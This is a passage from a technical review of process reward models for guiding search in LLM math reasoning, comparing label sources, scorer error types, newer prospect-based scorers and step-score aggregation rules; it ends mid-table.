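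Their method uses the same PRMs but estimates how reliable each score is. It scores every prefix seven times while randomly switching off a small part of the PRM, and treats disagreement among the scores as uncertainty. It then runs further checks on prefixes that are uncertain but promising. In one example, Math-Shepherd gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct step, which is a reward inversion. The repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.18 for the wrong step and 0.03 for the correct one.

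The method beat best-of-N in all 15 combinations of policy and PRM on MATH, by 3.6 to 14.2 points. A small controller trained on other MATH problems sets the method's budgets, which gives it an advantage on this test, but a version with fixed settings also won all 15. With Math-Shepherd as the PRM, removing the uncertainty estimates from the fixed version put it behind best-of-N again for both policies with reported results. Accuracy dropped from 84.7% to 80.4% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 64.5% to 57.7% with Llama-3.1-8B.

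This success may not carry over to other designs. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* later tested a method with the same name, but trained a separate model to predict uncertainty and gave uncertain prefixes more continuations. That method only matched beam search.

Changing how the search selects prefixes can also help without a new scorer. Joo and Klabjan's search, which keeps the surviving prefixes varied, matched or beat best-of-N in all 16 of their settings, while plain beam search with the same PRM did worse than best-of-N in nine. The GPRM results described earlier are the clearest case of a better scorer improving search relative to best-of-N, though this took more tokens.

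A better scorer doesn't always favor search, because it improves best-of-N too. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, trained a 4-billion-parameter PRM for data analysis that can run code to check a step. Their policy was much larger than those in the mathematics studies, with 235 billion parameters. These are its accuracies on DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, at three increasing budgets:

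| Scorer and method | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| New PRM, best-of-N | 37.1% | 39.8% | 40.9% |
| New PRM, beam search | 35.3% | 38.0% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, best-of-N | 30.2% | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, beam search | 33.6% | 30.9% | 32.4% |
| Majority vote | 34.7% | 37.1% | 38.0% |

With the new PRM, beam search improved steadily as the budget grew, but best-of-N stayed about two points ahead. The mathematics PRM, though 18 times larger, did worse than a majority vote with either method.

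An earlier study, *When Is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning*, tested mathematics and database query writing, and found that a scorer had to be at least 90% accurate before tree search clearly beat re-ranking finished solutions. The 2026 results don't support a fixed threshold, since the same Qwen PRM helped weak policies but not the strongest one.

According to *Reasoning Is Not a Race* (2025), beam search with a PRM doesn't consistently beat methods without one on long chains of reasoning, because the expected quality of the steps either declines throughout or rises and then falls. Stopping the search when the PRM's scores indicated that quality had peaked gave better results than both approaches. This late problem is in the steps that the policy writes, whereas the early weakness in the 23-set study is in the PRM's scores.

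## What reward models are trained to predict, and the flawed steps they approve

In the tests by Song, Ma and colleagues, the Qwen PRM guided beam search better than Math-Shepherd did. The two PRMs differ in both their base models and their training labels. Wang and colleagues trained Math-Shepherd on Monte Carlo labels alone. The Qwen team at Alibaba first trained its PRMs the same way, with disappointing results. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how those labels led to errors in the team's PRMs and what worked better.

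### How Monte Carlo labels go wrong

A Monte Carlo label records whether a model reached the right answer after a step, which is a poor guide to whether the step is true. Suppose the problem is to find the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a perimeter of 30. The right answer is 50 (10 × 5). One step wrongly adds the length and width to 30, which makes the width 10. Seven of eight completions from that step multiply 20 by 10 and answer 200. The eighth checks the perimeter, gets 60 instead of 30, halves both sides and answers 50. The soft label is 0.125, but the hard label is 1 because one completion reached the right answer, so the PRM is trained to treat the step as correct.

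The opposite mistake happens when a step is correct but all eight of the completing model's attempts to finish the solution fail, so the PRM is trained to label the step as wrong.

If q is the chance that one completion succeeds, n completions give a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ:

| Chance that one completion succeeds | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled correct with 8 completions | 15% | 34% | 57% | 83% |
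| Labeled correct with 64 completions | 73% | 96% | 99.9% | ~100% |

The formula does not depend on whether the step is true. Extra completions increase the number of correct steps accepted, but also the number of false ones.

For a search, the positive label on the rectangle step is partly right, because the prefix can still lead to a correct answer. But a hard label gives the same mark to a prefix that succeeds once in eight attempts and one that succeeds every time, and a search may have to choose between them. Soft labels preserve that distinction. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found little difference between hard and soft labels on their raw data, and hard labels did clearly better after they filtered the data. Requiring more than one success for a positive label also made the PRM worse. They tested these choices on best-of-8 and on finding errors, but not in a search.

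### Completions, a model judge and people

To compare label sources, Zhang and colleagues trained three 7-billion-parameter PRMs. Two were trained on the same 860,000 solutions, one with step labels from Monte Carlo completions and the other with labels from a 72-billion-parameter language model that judged each solution's steps. The third was trained on the human labels in PRM800K.

They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score for each problem set is the harmonic mean of the PRM's success rates on flawed and correct solutions, so a PRM that approves everything scores zero. The middle columns show the two rates on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sets.

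| Labels | Solutions | ProcessBench average | Omni-MATH, errors found | Omni-MATH, correct solutions accepted | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12.1% | 54.4% | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 22.3% | 95.4% | 65.3% |
| Human | 264,000 | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 64.9% |

On Omni-MATH, the Monte Carlo PRM missed most errors and rejected nearly half of the correct solutions. The comparison with the model judge is cleaner because only the labels differ. The human-labeled PRM was also trained on different solutions, but it performed better with less than a third of the data.

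In best-of-8 the order is reversed. Zhang and colleagues explain this by what best-of-8 counts, which is only the final answer. Their policy often reached right answers through flawed steps, especially on hard problems. A PRM that marks such a solution down may choose a worse answer, while one that misses the flaw loses nothing. This is plausible, but the one-point gap between Monte Carlo and human labels is small, and about two-thirds of it comes from one of the seven test sets, Minerva Math. All three PRMs also did worse than a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. (The comparison multiplied the step scores, a rule that suits human labels better than Monte Carlo labels, so the rule doesn't explain the reversal.)

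ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer and at least one wrong step. The published averages below give the seven such solutions from GSM8K the same total weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH, so the last column pools all 521 solutions.

| PRM | Published average | All 521 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen base model with Math-Shepherd's labels | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 9.7% | 11.7% |
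| Math-Shepherd | 13.9% | 14.0% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 27.8% | 16.5% |
| Qwen base model with human labels | 38.2% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 53.9% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 58.1% | 65.6% |

Only the two PRMs that the Qwen team released found the error more than half the time. A miss doesn't always mean that the PRM approved the flawed step, since flagging a different step also counts as a miss.

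Several open PRMs seem to base their scores mainly on the final answer. Math-Shepherd, Skywork-PRM-7B and two others each gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. A search can't use that signal to compare partial solutions, which have no answer yet.

The Qwen team's remedy was *consensus filtering*, which kept a solution only if the completions and the model judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 accuracy hardly changed. The filter probably works because the two labelers make different mistakes. Completions can succeed by luck after a wrong step, which doesn't affect a judge that reads the step, and the judge can misread a step without changing whether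 the completions succeed.

The released 7-billion-parameter PRM, which also learned from filtered data, averages 73.5 on ProcessBench. The judge itself, used directly, scores 61.2.

### Four kinds of scoring error

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* sorts the scoring errors its researchers saw during searches into four kinds, with examples.

- *Over-criticism* is a low score for a correct step. One solution simplifies √242 to 11√2, which is right. The PRM gave 0.84 to the step that rewrites 242 as 2 × 11 × 11, but only 0.53 to the simplification and 0.46 to the final answer.
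- *Error neglect* is a high score for a wrong step. In a right triangle with its right angle at E, sin D is 0.7 and EF is 7. The solution divides EF by the leg DE instead of the hypotenuse DF and concludes that DE is 10. The true length is √51, about 7.1. The wrong formula scored 0.90, and the wrong answer 0.99.
- *Error localization bias* is a low score in the wrong place. A competition solution about a triangle and two tangents starts with a passage that scored 0.20. The next passage scored 0.66, although it makes one length half of another after the first passage had shown them to be equal. The ending, with the wrong answer 157 (the right one is 113), scored 0.92. The example isn't a perfect one, because the first passage also contains a false claim.
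- *Scoring bias* is a difference in score between equally correct steps. Two solutions to a puzzle about bags of gold coins both end with the right answer, 203. One states it in a closing step of 31 tokens, which scored 0.68. The other puts much of the algebra and the answer into a single step of 283 tokens, which scored 0.12.

The coin example doesn't isolate length, because the longer step also contains more work to check. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* provides other evidence of a length effect by comparing two PRMs whose training steps averaged 46.6 and 58.4 tokens. With the same policy and budget, searches guided by the second PRM used nearly twice as many tokens. In one case, the search guided by the first PRM took 890 tokens and answered 660, although the problem allowed only the digits 0 and 2. The search guided by the second took 2,419 tokens and found the right answer, 2220. Both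 final answers scored 0.81, each from the PRM that guided its search.

### Why shared errors don't average out

In Dalal and colleagues' model of a noisy score, each candidate has its own random error, whereas a preference for short steps affects all candidates with short steps in the same way.

Suppose a correct prefix deserves a score 0.10 higher than a wrong one, but the PRM adds 0.15 to the wrong one because of its style. Each score also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correct prefix then scores higher in 43% of comparisons. Averaging 100 scores with independent noise for each prefix would cut the noise to a tenth, and the correct prefix would score higher only 4% of the time. Without the style bonus, the correct prefix would score higher 64% of the time with single scores and nearly 100% of the time with the same averaging.

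Sampling more candidates doesn't remove a shared error either. New candidates in the favored style get the same bonus, and continuations often follow the style of their prefix, so the advantage can last for many rounds. Joo and Klabjan's method accounts for such errors by keeping a varied set of prefixes.

### Is approving a wrong step worse than rejecting a right one?

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that PRMs do more harm by approving wrong steps (false positives) than by rejecting correct ones (false negatives). Part of the evidence comes from *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark made by having GPT-4o plant errors in correct solutions. On this benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B approved 69.3% of the wrong steps and rejected only 4.3% of the correct ones.

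Agrawal and colleagues trace this leniency to training data such as PRM800K, where nearly three-quarters of the steps are correct. Ordinary training scores each step separately, so a PRM can do well by approving whenever it is unsure. Not every PRM is lenient. In their comparison, GenPRM-7B rejected almost half of the correct steps and approved only 26% of the wrong ones.

Their theorem concerns best-of-N with a scorer that only approves or rejects. Let p be the share of correct solutions, α the scorer's false-positive rate and β its false-negative rate. With many samples, the scorer is sure to approve some solutions, and the program picks one of them.

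- If the scorer makes only false positives, accuracy approaches p / [p + (1 − p)α]. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.3, it can't get past 77%, however many samples the policy writes.
- If the scorer makes only false negatives, every approved solution is correct. Accuracy approaches 100%, and rejected correct solutions merely delay it.

Real scorers make both kinds of error, so the limit becomes p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α]. If the scorer in the first example also rejects half of the correct solutions, the limit drops from 77% to 62.5%. False negatives therefore lower the limit unless the scorer never approves a wrong solution, in which case they only cause delay.

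The argument also depends on being able to sample again. In best-of-N, another correct solution may turn up later, but beam search cannot return to a rejected prefix, which is why Joo and Klabjan reached the opposite conclusion.

A calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose a pool contains exactly one viable prefix. The scorer approves or rejects each candidate, and the search fills its places with approved candidates first, choosing at random among those with the same verdict. The table gives the chance that the search drops the viable prefix in one round.

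| Search | Error rate | Only false positives | Only false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 1 of 8 | 30% | 61% | 26% |
| Keeps 8 of 64 | 30% | 58% | 26% |
| Keeps 8 of 64 | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| Keeps 4 of 8 | 30% | 3% | 15% |

False positives do more damage when the wrong candidates they let in outnumber the places in the beam. With 64 candidates and a 30% false-positive rate, about 19 wrong prefixes compete with the viable one for eight places. At 10%, about six do, so the viable prefix usually survives if the scorer approves it, and the greater danger is that the scorer rejects it. Even if a scorer never approves a wrong step, a 9% risk of losing the viable path in each round adds up to a 60% chance of losing it over ten rounds.

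When the pool contains several viable prefixes, false positives again become the more harmful error. If eight of 64 prefixes are viable and the error rate is 30%, false negatives almost never remove all eight, as long as the errors are independent. False positives still do so in roughly 2 or 3% of rounds. Agrawal and colleagues are therefore probably right that false positives should be reduced first for a lenient PRM in a search with a small beam and a large pool. But their reason, that false negatives only slow the search down, doesn't hold for beam search.

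Beam search has no fixed cutoff for approval, so its results depend on whether the PRM ranks correct prefixes above wrong ones. PRISM, the training method in the same paper, targets this ranking directly. The PRM scores a correct and a wrong next step for the same prefix as r₊ and r₋, and training minimizes −log σ(r₊ − r₋), where σ is the logistic function. The loss is large whenever the wrong step scores higher. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. To get about 220,000, the researchers also treated later steps of a solution as wrong next steps. For example, writing down the root of a quadratic equation before simplifying the equation counts as wrong.

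PRISM lowered the Qwen PRM's false-positive rate on PRMBENCH from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the false-negative rate rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. Some of the new rejections may result from the added pairs, which train the PRM to reject true steps that come too early. This could make a search discard some valid shortcuts, but could also help it reject candidates that skip the working, such as the very short solutions Snell and colleagues found.

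Guided search improved on all three test sets, by up to 22%. This suggests that the exchange was worthwhile for this PRM, although the mathematics tests were small (100 MATH problems and the AIME 2024 competition). Agrawal and colleagues say the benefit is larger in guided search than in best-of-N, but the largest gain they quote, 33%, is for best-of-N.

### Correct steps that lead nowhere

A PRM that never mistook a wrong step for a correct one could still guide a search badly. Take the sum 1·2 + 2·3 + … + 99·100, and suppose a small policy solves this problem 30% of the time. It proposes two first steps, both correct:

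| First step | Correctness score | Chance of finishing correctly from here |
|---|---|---|
| The first three terms are 2, 6 and 12 | 0.98 | 28% |
| k(k + 1) = [k(k + 1)(k + 2) − (k − 1)k(k + 1)] / 3 | 0.91 | 90% |

The second step turns the sum into one in which nearly everything cancels, leaving 99·100·101/3 = 333,300. This step is harder to verify than the list of terms, so a PRM trained on correctness may well score it lower, and a greedy search then keeps the list. The search can still reach the correct answer from there, since the policy could propose the identity again in the next round. But the identity may again score lower than an equally true step, such as stating that the fourth term is 20.

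PRMs are bad at spotting redundant steps, which Song, Su and colleagues define as steps that could be removed without affecting the correctness of the solution. On solutions with planted redundancy, 14 open PRMs averaged 50.5, compared with 80.2 for people, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 49.0. A redundant step is still correct, and most of these PRMs learned to approve correct steps, so approving one isn't exactly a malfunction.

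The Qwen team tested greedy search with eight candidates per step, guided by their 72-billion-parameter PRM. The search averaged 66.6%, about the same as best-of-8 with an outcome reward model (66.5%). The team suggested that models that predict future success might suit search better than models that judge whether each step is correct.

### Three scorers trained on where a prefix leads

OVMs already predict future success, but Yu and colleagues found that they too can discard every viable prefix. Three newer scorers define the prediction differently.

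| Scorer | What it predicts | Training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), 2025 | The chance that a step is the first to make a correct answer unreachable | Math-Shepherd's step labels and final answers |
| Prefix Utility Model (PUM), June 2026 | How much a prefix raises the chance of solving the problem | Solve rates of six small models with and without the prefix |
| Reasoning State Propagation (RSP), September 2026 | The chances that a step introduces an error or repairs an earlier one | A fifth of PRM800K, plus final answers |

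**CRM.** Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, call the predicted chance h(t). It assumes that no earlier step has already ruined the solution. The score of a prefix is the chance that it is still sound:

S(t) = [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(t)]

If h is 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 for the first three steps, the score S falls from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.68. At the last step, S is the predicted chance that the answer is right, which ties the step scores to the outcome. S can never rise from one step to the next, even when a step corrects an earlier mistake.

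In beam search on the 500 MATH problems, raising the number of samples per problem from 4 to the maximum of 100 increased Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy from 54.1% to 63.0% with CRM, and from 51.8% to 58.0% with an ordinary PRM. With the 7-billion-parameter version, CRM reached 64.1% and the PRM 60.1%. Llama-3.1-8B hardly benefited from more samples. Its accuracy with CRM rose from 40.2% to 41.0%, and another scorer did slightly better at 100 samples, reaching 41.3%.

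When CRM was trained only on whether each solution ended correctly, its best-of-N accuracy fell from 47.0% with 8 samples to 38.2% with 128. When the training labels also marked the first wrong step, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 56.6% over the same range.

In *From Correctness to Utility*, Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026) define a prefix's *gain* as the solve rate with the prefix minus the solve rate without it. In the sum example, listing three terms has a gain of −2 points, and the identity has a gain of +60. They estimate solve rates from eight attempts by each of six small models, put the results on a common scale and average them. They then train a reward model called PUM to rank pairs of prefixes from the same problem.

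These are the beam-search results with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 500 MATH problems. PQM is an earlier scorer that also learns to rank steps by how likely they are to lead to a correct answer.

| Scorer | 4 samples | 8 samples | 20 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 43.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 23.0% |
| PQM | 42.8% | 45.0% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| CRM | 50.2% | 53.2% | 57.8% | 65.6% |
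| PUM | 57.4% | 60.0% | 68.0% | 73.6% |

The decline with the ordinary PRM is the largest described so far in PRM-guided search. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* reports that the same policy solves 49.8% of these problems with a single answer and no search. The search with 100 samples solved fewer than half as many, though differences in prompts or answer checking may explain part of the gap.

PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd's labels don't typically show a drop this large, though. The ordinary PRM in the CRM study was trained on the same labels, and when it guided search with a different version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy stayed at 39.5% with 100 samples. With Qwen2.5-3B in the PUM study, the PRM's accuracy rose to 72.8% at 20 samples before falling to 69.2%, while PUM reached 78.0%.

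Measuring gain instead of the plain chance of success can't change a ranking within one problem. The solve rate without a prefix, which is subtracted to get the gain, is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when PUM compares two of them, both in training and in a search. The identity beats the list of terms by 62 points under either measure. Zhou and colleagues attribute PUM's lead over PQM to measuring gain, but it must come from something else, perhaps from using six different models to estimate prospects or from the choice of pairs. Many of the pairs match prefixes from different solutions to within 5% of the same length, which should make it harder for PUM to learn a preference for long or short text.

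**RSP.** Gan and colleagues drop CRM's assumption that a ruined solution stays ruined. Their model predicts a break probability a and a repair probability b for each step, and updates the chance g that the reasoning so far is valid:

new g = g × (1 − a) + (1 − g) × b

Suppose an error has lowered g to 0.2, and the next step corrects it, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.8. The score rises to 0.83, whereas under CRM it would stay at 0.2 or fall.

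They ran beam searches that kept four prefixes and extended each in 4, 8 or 12 ways. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B. All the scorers except the Qwen PRM used a 4-billion-parameter base model. Accuracy on the 500 MATH problems was as follows:

| Scorer | 4 extensions | 8 extensions | 12 extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on human step labels | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.4% |
| CRM with extra outcome labels | 68.5% | 68.2% | 69.9% |
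| OVM | 73.1% | 75.2% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 74.8% | 74.0% | 75.8% |
| RSP | 76.0% | 78.6% | 79.8% |

In the same paper's best-of-N experiments, a single sample from this policy was right 65.8% of the time. If the generation settings were the same, the search guided by human step labels did worse than a single sample. CRM also did worse than a plain OVM here, despite its good results elsewhere.

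Training RSP on one type of label at a time more directly separates whether a step is correct from whether it is likely to lead to a correct answer. The search column gives the average score across MATH and a Chinese exam set.

| Labels used to train RSP | ProcessBench | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Human step labels only | 58.3 | 59.7% |
| Final answers only | 56.2 | 69.5% |
| Both | 65.8 | 72.2% |

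The version trained only on step labels was slightly better at finding errors but ten points worse at guiding a search. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* found that PRMs with better error detection generally gave better results at test time, so the two abilities often go together, but not always.

The labels also differed in quantity and origin. RSP was trained on three solutions with outcome labels for every one with step labels, and the step labels describe solutions by a GPT-4-based model, which Snell and colleagues had already found a poor match for another policy. Human step labels on the policy's own solutions might do better. Disabling the repair probability lowered beam search performance by 3.3 points, so part of RSP's advantage comes from keeping prefixes that contain a mistake the policy has since corrected.

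## Scoring the latest step, the weakest step or all steps

The labels used to train a PRM also affect how its step scores should be combined. If a score predicts from all the steps so far whether the final answer will be correct, the latest score can represent the whole path. If each score covers only one step, the earlier scores are needed too. Researchers have often compared aggregation rules, but nearly always on finished solutions, where a bad ranking can't end a search early.

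### How the rule decides the winner

Suppose the problem is to solve 2(x + 3) = 20. Two solutions start by copying the equation, and the PRM gives that step 0.9. The correct solution then expands the bracket to 2x + 6 = 20 (scored 0.85) and gets x = 7 (0.80). The wrong one expands it to 2x + 3 = 20 (0.15) and gets x = 8.5 (0.95). Its last step follows correctly from the false line before it, so a high score is reasonable from a PRM that judges steps one at a time.

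On another problem, a correct solution has an unusual but valid second step that the PRM wrongly scores as an error. The solution's three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.95. A competing solution contains a subtle error but scores 0.7 on every step.

| Rule | Equation: correct | Equation: wrong | False alarm: correct | False alarm: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest step | 0.80 | **0.95** | **0.95** | 0.70 |
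| Minimum | **0.80** | 0.15 | 0.20 | **0.70** |
| Product | **0.61** | 0.13 | 0.17 | **0.34** |
| Average | **0.85** | 0.67 | 0.68 | **0.70** |

Bold marks the winner of each pair. Latest-step scoring ranks the wrong path higher in the equation example, where the other rules favor the correct one, but it is the only rule that ranks the correct path higher in the false-alarm example.

The wrong solution to the equation and the correct solution with the false alarm have almost the same scores, so no rule could reliably distinguish them using the scores alone. The best choice of rule depends on how often a low score followed by a high one marks a real error.

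On PRMBENCH, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B flagged 31% of the wrong steps and 4% of the correct ones. If one step in ten is wrong, roughly 44% of flagged steps are wrong, compared with about 7% of unflagged steps. More than half of the flags are then false alarms, but a flag is still a strong reason to prefer another path. A rule that ignores the flag after one step loses useful information.

### When the latest score is enough

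Let V(t) be the true chance that the policy reaches the right answer from a prefix of t steps. V(t) equals the average of V(t + 1) over all the next steps the policy might write. Earlier values are forecasts of the same event based on less of the solution. If the PRM estimated V perfectly, its earlier scores would add no information to the latest one.

Combining step scores by taking their minimum or product can rank a wrong solution above a correct one. In the problem about daps and baps, the correct solution scored 0.21, 0.32, 0.31, 0.60, 0.87 and 0.92. Its minimum is 0.21 and its product is 0.01, even though the PRM finally rated the answer almost certain to be correct. A wrong two-step solution with scores of 0.30 and 0.35 would rank above it under either rule. The minimum here reflects only how uncertain the outcome was after the first step.

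Real forecasts are noisy, so earlier scores can still help a little. If a step barely changes the chance of reaching a correct answer, the scores before and after it are two estimates of nearly the same quantity, and averaging them reduces the noise.

A PRM that judges correctness calls for a different rule. Let p(t) be the chance that step t is correct, given that all the earlier steps are. The chance that the whole path is correct is then exactly p(1) × p(2) × … × p(t), which is the product rule. The latest factor alone omits every earlier risk. (CRM builds this product into its score, so its latest score does cover the whole path.)

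The condition "given that all the earlier steps are correct" no longer holds after an error. In the Qwen team's trials, Zhang and colleagues removed every step after the first one labeled incorrect, because they considered the validity of those later steps irrelevant and feared that including them would confuse the model. They used the same procedure to build the data for their released PRMs. The human labelers of PRM800K also mostly stopped at the first mistake. PRMs trained this way have therefore seen few or no examples of steps that follow an error.

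Their scores after an error are therefore extrapolations. Such a PRM might give x = 8.5 a low score because the solution is already wrong, or a high one because the subtraction and division are right. The minimum score is safer here, since it stays at 0.15 or below whatever the later steps score. Monte Carlo labels can train a PRM to keep scoring steps low after an error if the training data includes those steps, because most completions from them also fail. ProcessBench marks the first wrong step in a solution, so plotting a PRM's scores after that step would show whether they stay low.

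### Noise over many steps

The rules also respond differently to random error. Suppose each score is the step's true quality plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. A sound step has quality q and a wrong one has quality q − d. After T steps:

- **Latest step.** The noise is σ, however long the path. A wrong step lowers the score by d while it is the newest step and by nothing afterwards.
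- **Average.** The noise shrinks to σ/√T, but one wrong step lowers the score by only d/T. The ratio of effect to noise is d/(σ√T), so a single error gets harder to see as the path grows.
- **Product.** Taking logarithms turns it into a sum. Each step adds noise of about σ/q, which makes σ√T/q in total. A wrong step lowers the sum by log[q/(q − d)] at any length.
- **Minimum.** The lowest of T noisy scores falls below q even if every step is sound. With normal noise, it is 1.16σ lower on average for 5 steps, 1.54σ for 10 and 1.87σ for 20.

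The next table compares a sound path with one that has a single wrong step somewhere before the latest. Sound steps have quality 0.9, the wrong step has 0.6, and σ is 0.1. (Real scores can't exceed 1, so the normal noise is a simplification.)

| Chance that the sound path scores higher | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest step | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average | 83% | 75% | 68% |
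| Product | 86% | 79% | 72% |
| Minimum | 95% | 92% | 89% |

If the wrong step is the newest one, latest-step scoring ranks the pair correctly 98% of the time. One step later it is guessing.

The minimum does well because the noise is mild, but it can do worse when errors are rare and large. If a PRM wrongly rejects 4.3% of correct steps, as the Qwen PRM did on PRMBENCH, and these errors are independent, a correct 10-step solution has a 36% chance of containing at least one false alarm, and a 20-step solution has a 58% chance. Each false alarm lowers the minimum for the rest of the path, whereas it affects the latest score for only one step. The best rule therefore depends on the size of the PRM's typical errors as well as on its labels. None of the rules removes an error that affects every step of a path in the same way, such as a preference for a certain style.

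### Long solutions and missing steps

When step scores are between 0 and 1, their product falls with every step. A correct 12-step solution that scores 0.95 at each step has a product of 0.54. A wrong 4-step solution that scores 0.87 at each step has a product of 0.57, so it ranks higher even though each of its steps scored lower. Scoring by the latest step, the minimum or the average would rank the correct solution higher.

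The *geometric mean* corrects for length by taking the T-th root of the product, which gives 0.95 and 0.87 in this example. It ranks paths with the same number of steps exactly as the product does.

Averages have the opposite weakness, because filler can raise them. In the equation example, the wrong solution averages 0.67 and the correct one 0.85. Adding six closing remarks scored at 0.95 would raise the wrong solution's average to 0.86, putting it ahead. With a geometric mean, it would take 14 such remarks. Snell and colleagues' searches produced this kind of high-scoring filler.

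*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured how much the product of step scores favors solutions with a step missing. Deleting a step with score s divides the product by s, so the product rises whenever s is below 1, even if the argument needed that step. With scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, deleting the third step raises the product by 43%, from 0.45 to 0.65. The geometric mean rises by 5%, and only because the deleted score was below the mean. This calculation leaves the other scores unchanged, but a real PRM rescores the shortened text and may give the later steps lower scores because of the gap.

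To include that effect, Zheng used pools of 32 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems generated by QwQ-32B-Preview, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Zheng removed one step from a solution, scored the shortened version with the PRM and put it into the pool in place of another solution, then recorded whether each rule's selection changed.

The product changed its selection more often than the geometric mean did in all 14 combinations of seven scorers and two problem sets. The difference averaged 9.6 percentage points, ranging from 0.7 to 26.7. The product was also less stable than the minimum (by 10.1 points) and the latest step (by 12.7).

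The effect was small for the Qwen PRM. Excluding cases where the replacement removed a rule's original choice, the product changed its selection on 12 of 397 GSM8K problems and the geometric mean on 7. On MATH, the product changed its selection on 17 of 302 problems and the geometric mean on 11. The difference between the two rules is not statistically significant on either dataset under an exact test.

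Instability didn't lead to wrong answers either. With the Qwen PRM and unedited pools, both rules got 447 of 500 GSM8K problems right. On MATH, the product got 372 of 500 and the geometric mean 369, although they chose different solutions on 216 problems. A solution with a gap in its working often still has the right answer.

### Comparisons on finished solutions

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found that the product and the minimum of the step scores performed about equally with their human-labeled PRM. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) extended the comparison to seven rules, including the maximum and two averages of transformed scores. It used PRMs based on the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a mathematics model. Some of the PRMs learned from PRM800K's human labels and others from Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels.

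The minimum step score worked well in best-of-N, and the product of the step scores worked well in weighted voting. The last step's score did poorly with reward models trained on human labels and much better with those trained on Monte Carlo labels. It also did better with reward models trained on both step labels and final answers.

Snell and colleagues then found that the last step's score worked better than the minimum or the product of the step scores for their PRM. They attribute the difference from earlier results to their soft Monte Carlo labels. Using only the last score treats the PRM as an outcome reward model, but the PRM still beat a model trained purely as an outcome reward model. They suggest that step labels may help mainly by teaching the model a better internal representation of solutions.

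Zhang and colleagues also report that the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product and minimum of the step scores worked better for those trained on human or model-judged labels. They argue that the first group's scores are forecasts that depend on each other along a path, so they shouldn't be multiplied.

Their detailed results are less tidy. The table gives best-of-8 accuracy with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy, averaged over seven test sets.

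| PRM | Labels | Last step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen base model with Math-Shepherd's labels | Monte Carlo | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen base model with PRM800K's labels | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
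| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo, filtered by a model judge | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo, filtered by a model judge | 68.5 | 69.3 | 69.2 |

Using the last step's score worked best for only one of the four PRMs with plain Monte Carlo labels. Much of the shortfall came from MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice set where the last step's score trailed the product of all step scores by 1.3 to 5.5 points for these four PRMs. Without that set, the last step's score led by 0.7 and 1.0 points for two of them, including one RLHFlow model, was level for Math-Shepherd, and trailed by 1.2 points for the other RLHFlow model. A final step that only names an option may give a PRM little to judge, though nobody has tested this.

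With a 72-billion-parameter policy, using the last step's score was not clearly better than the alternatives for any PRM. On MMLU-STEM, RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B reached 67.1% with the last step's score and 83.4% with the product of all step scores.

The last score can also work poorly when labels are based on outcomes. The two EurusPRM models derive their step scores from a model trained on whole solutions. With the 7-billion-parameter policy, they did about four points worse using the last score than using the minimum.

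Cinquin and colleagues tested six rules with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on 23 test sets. The last column gives the correlation between the path score and a correct answer, averaged over the sets.

| Rule | Best-of-8 accuracy | p-value against last step | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
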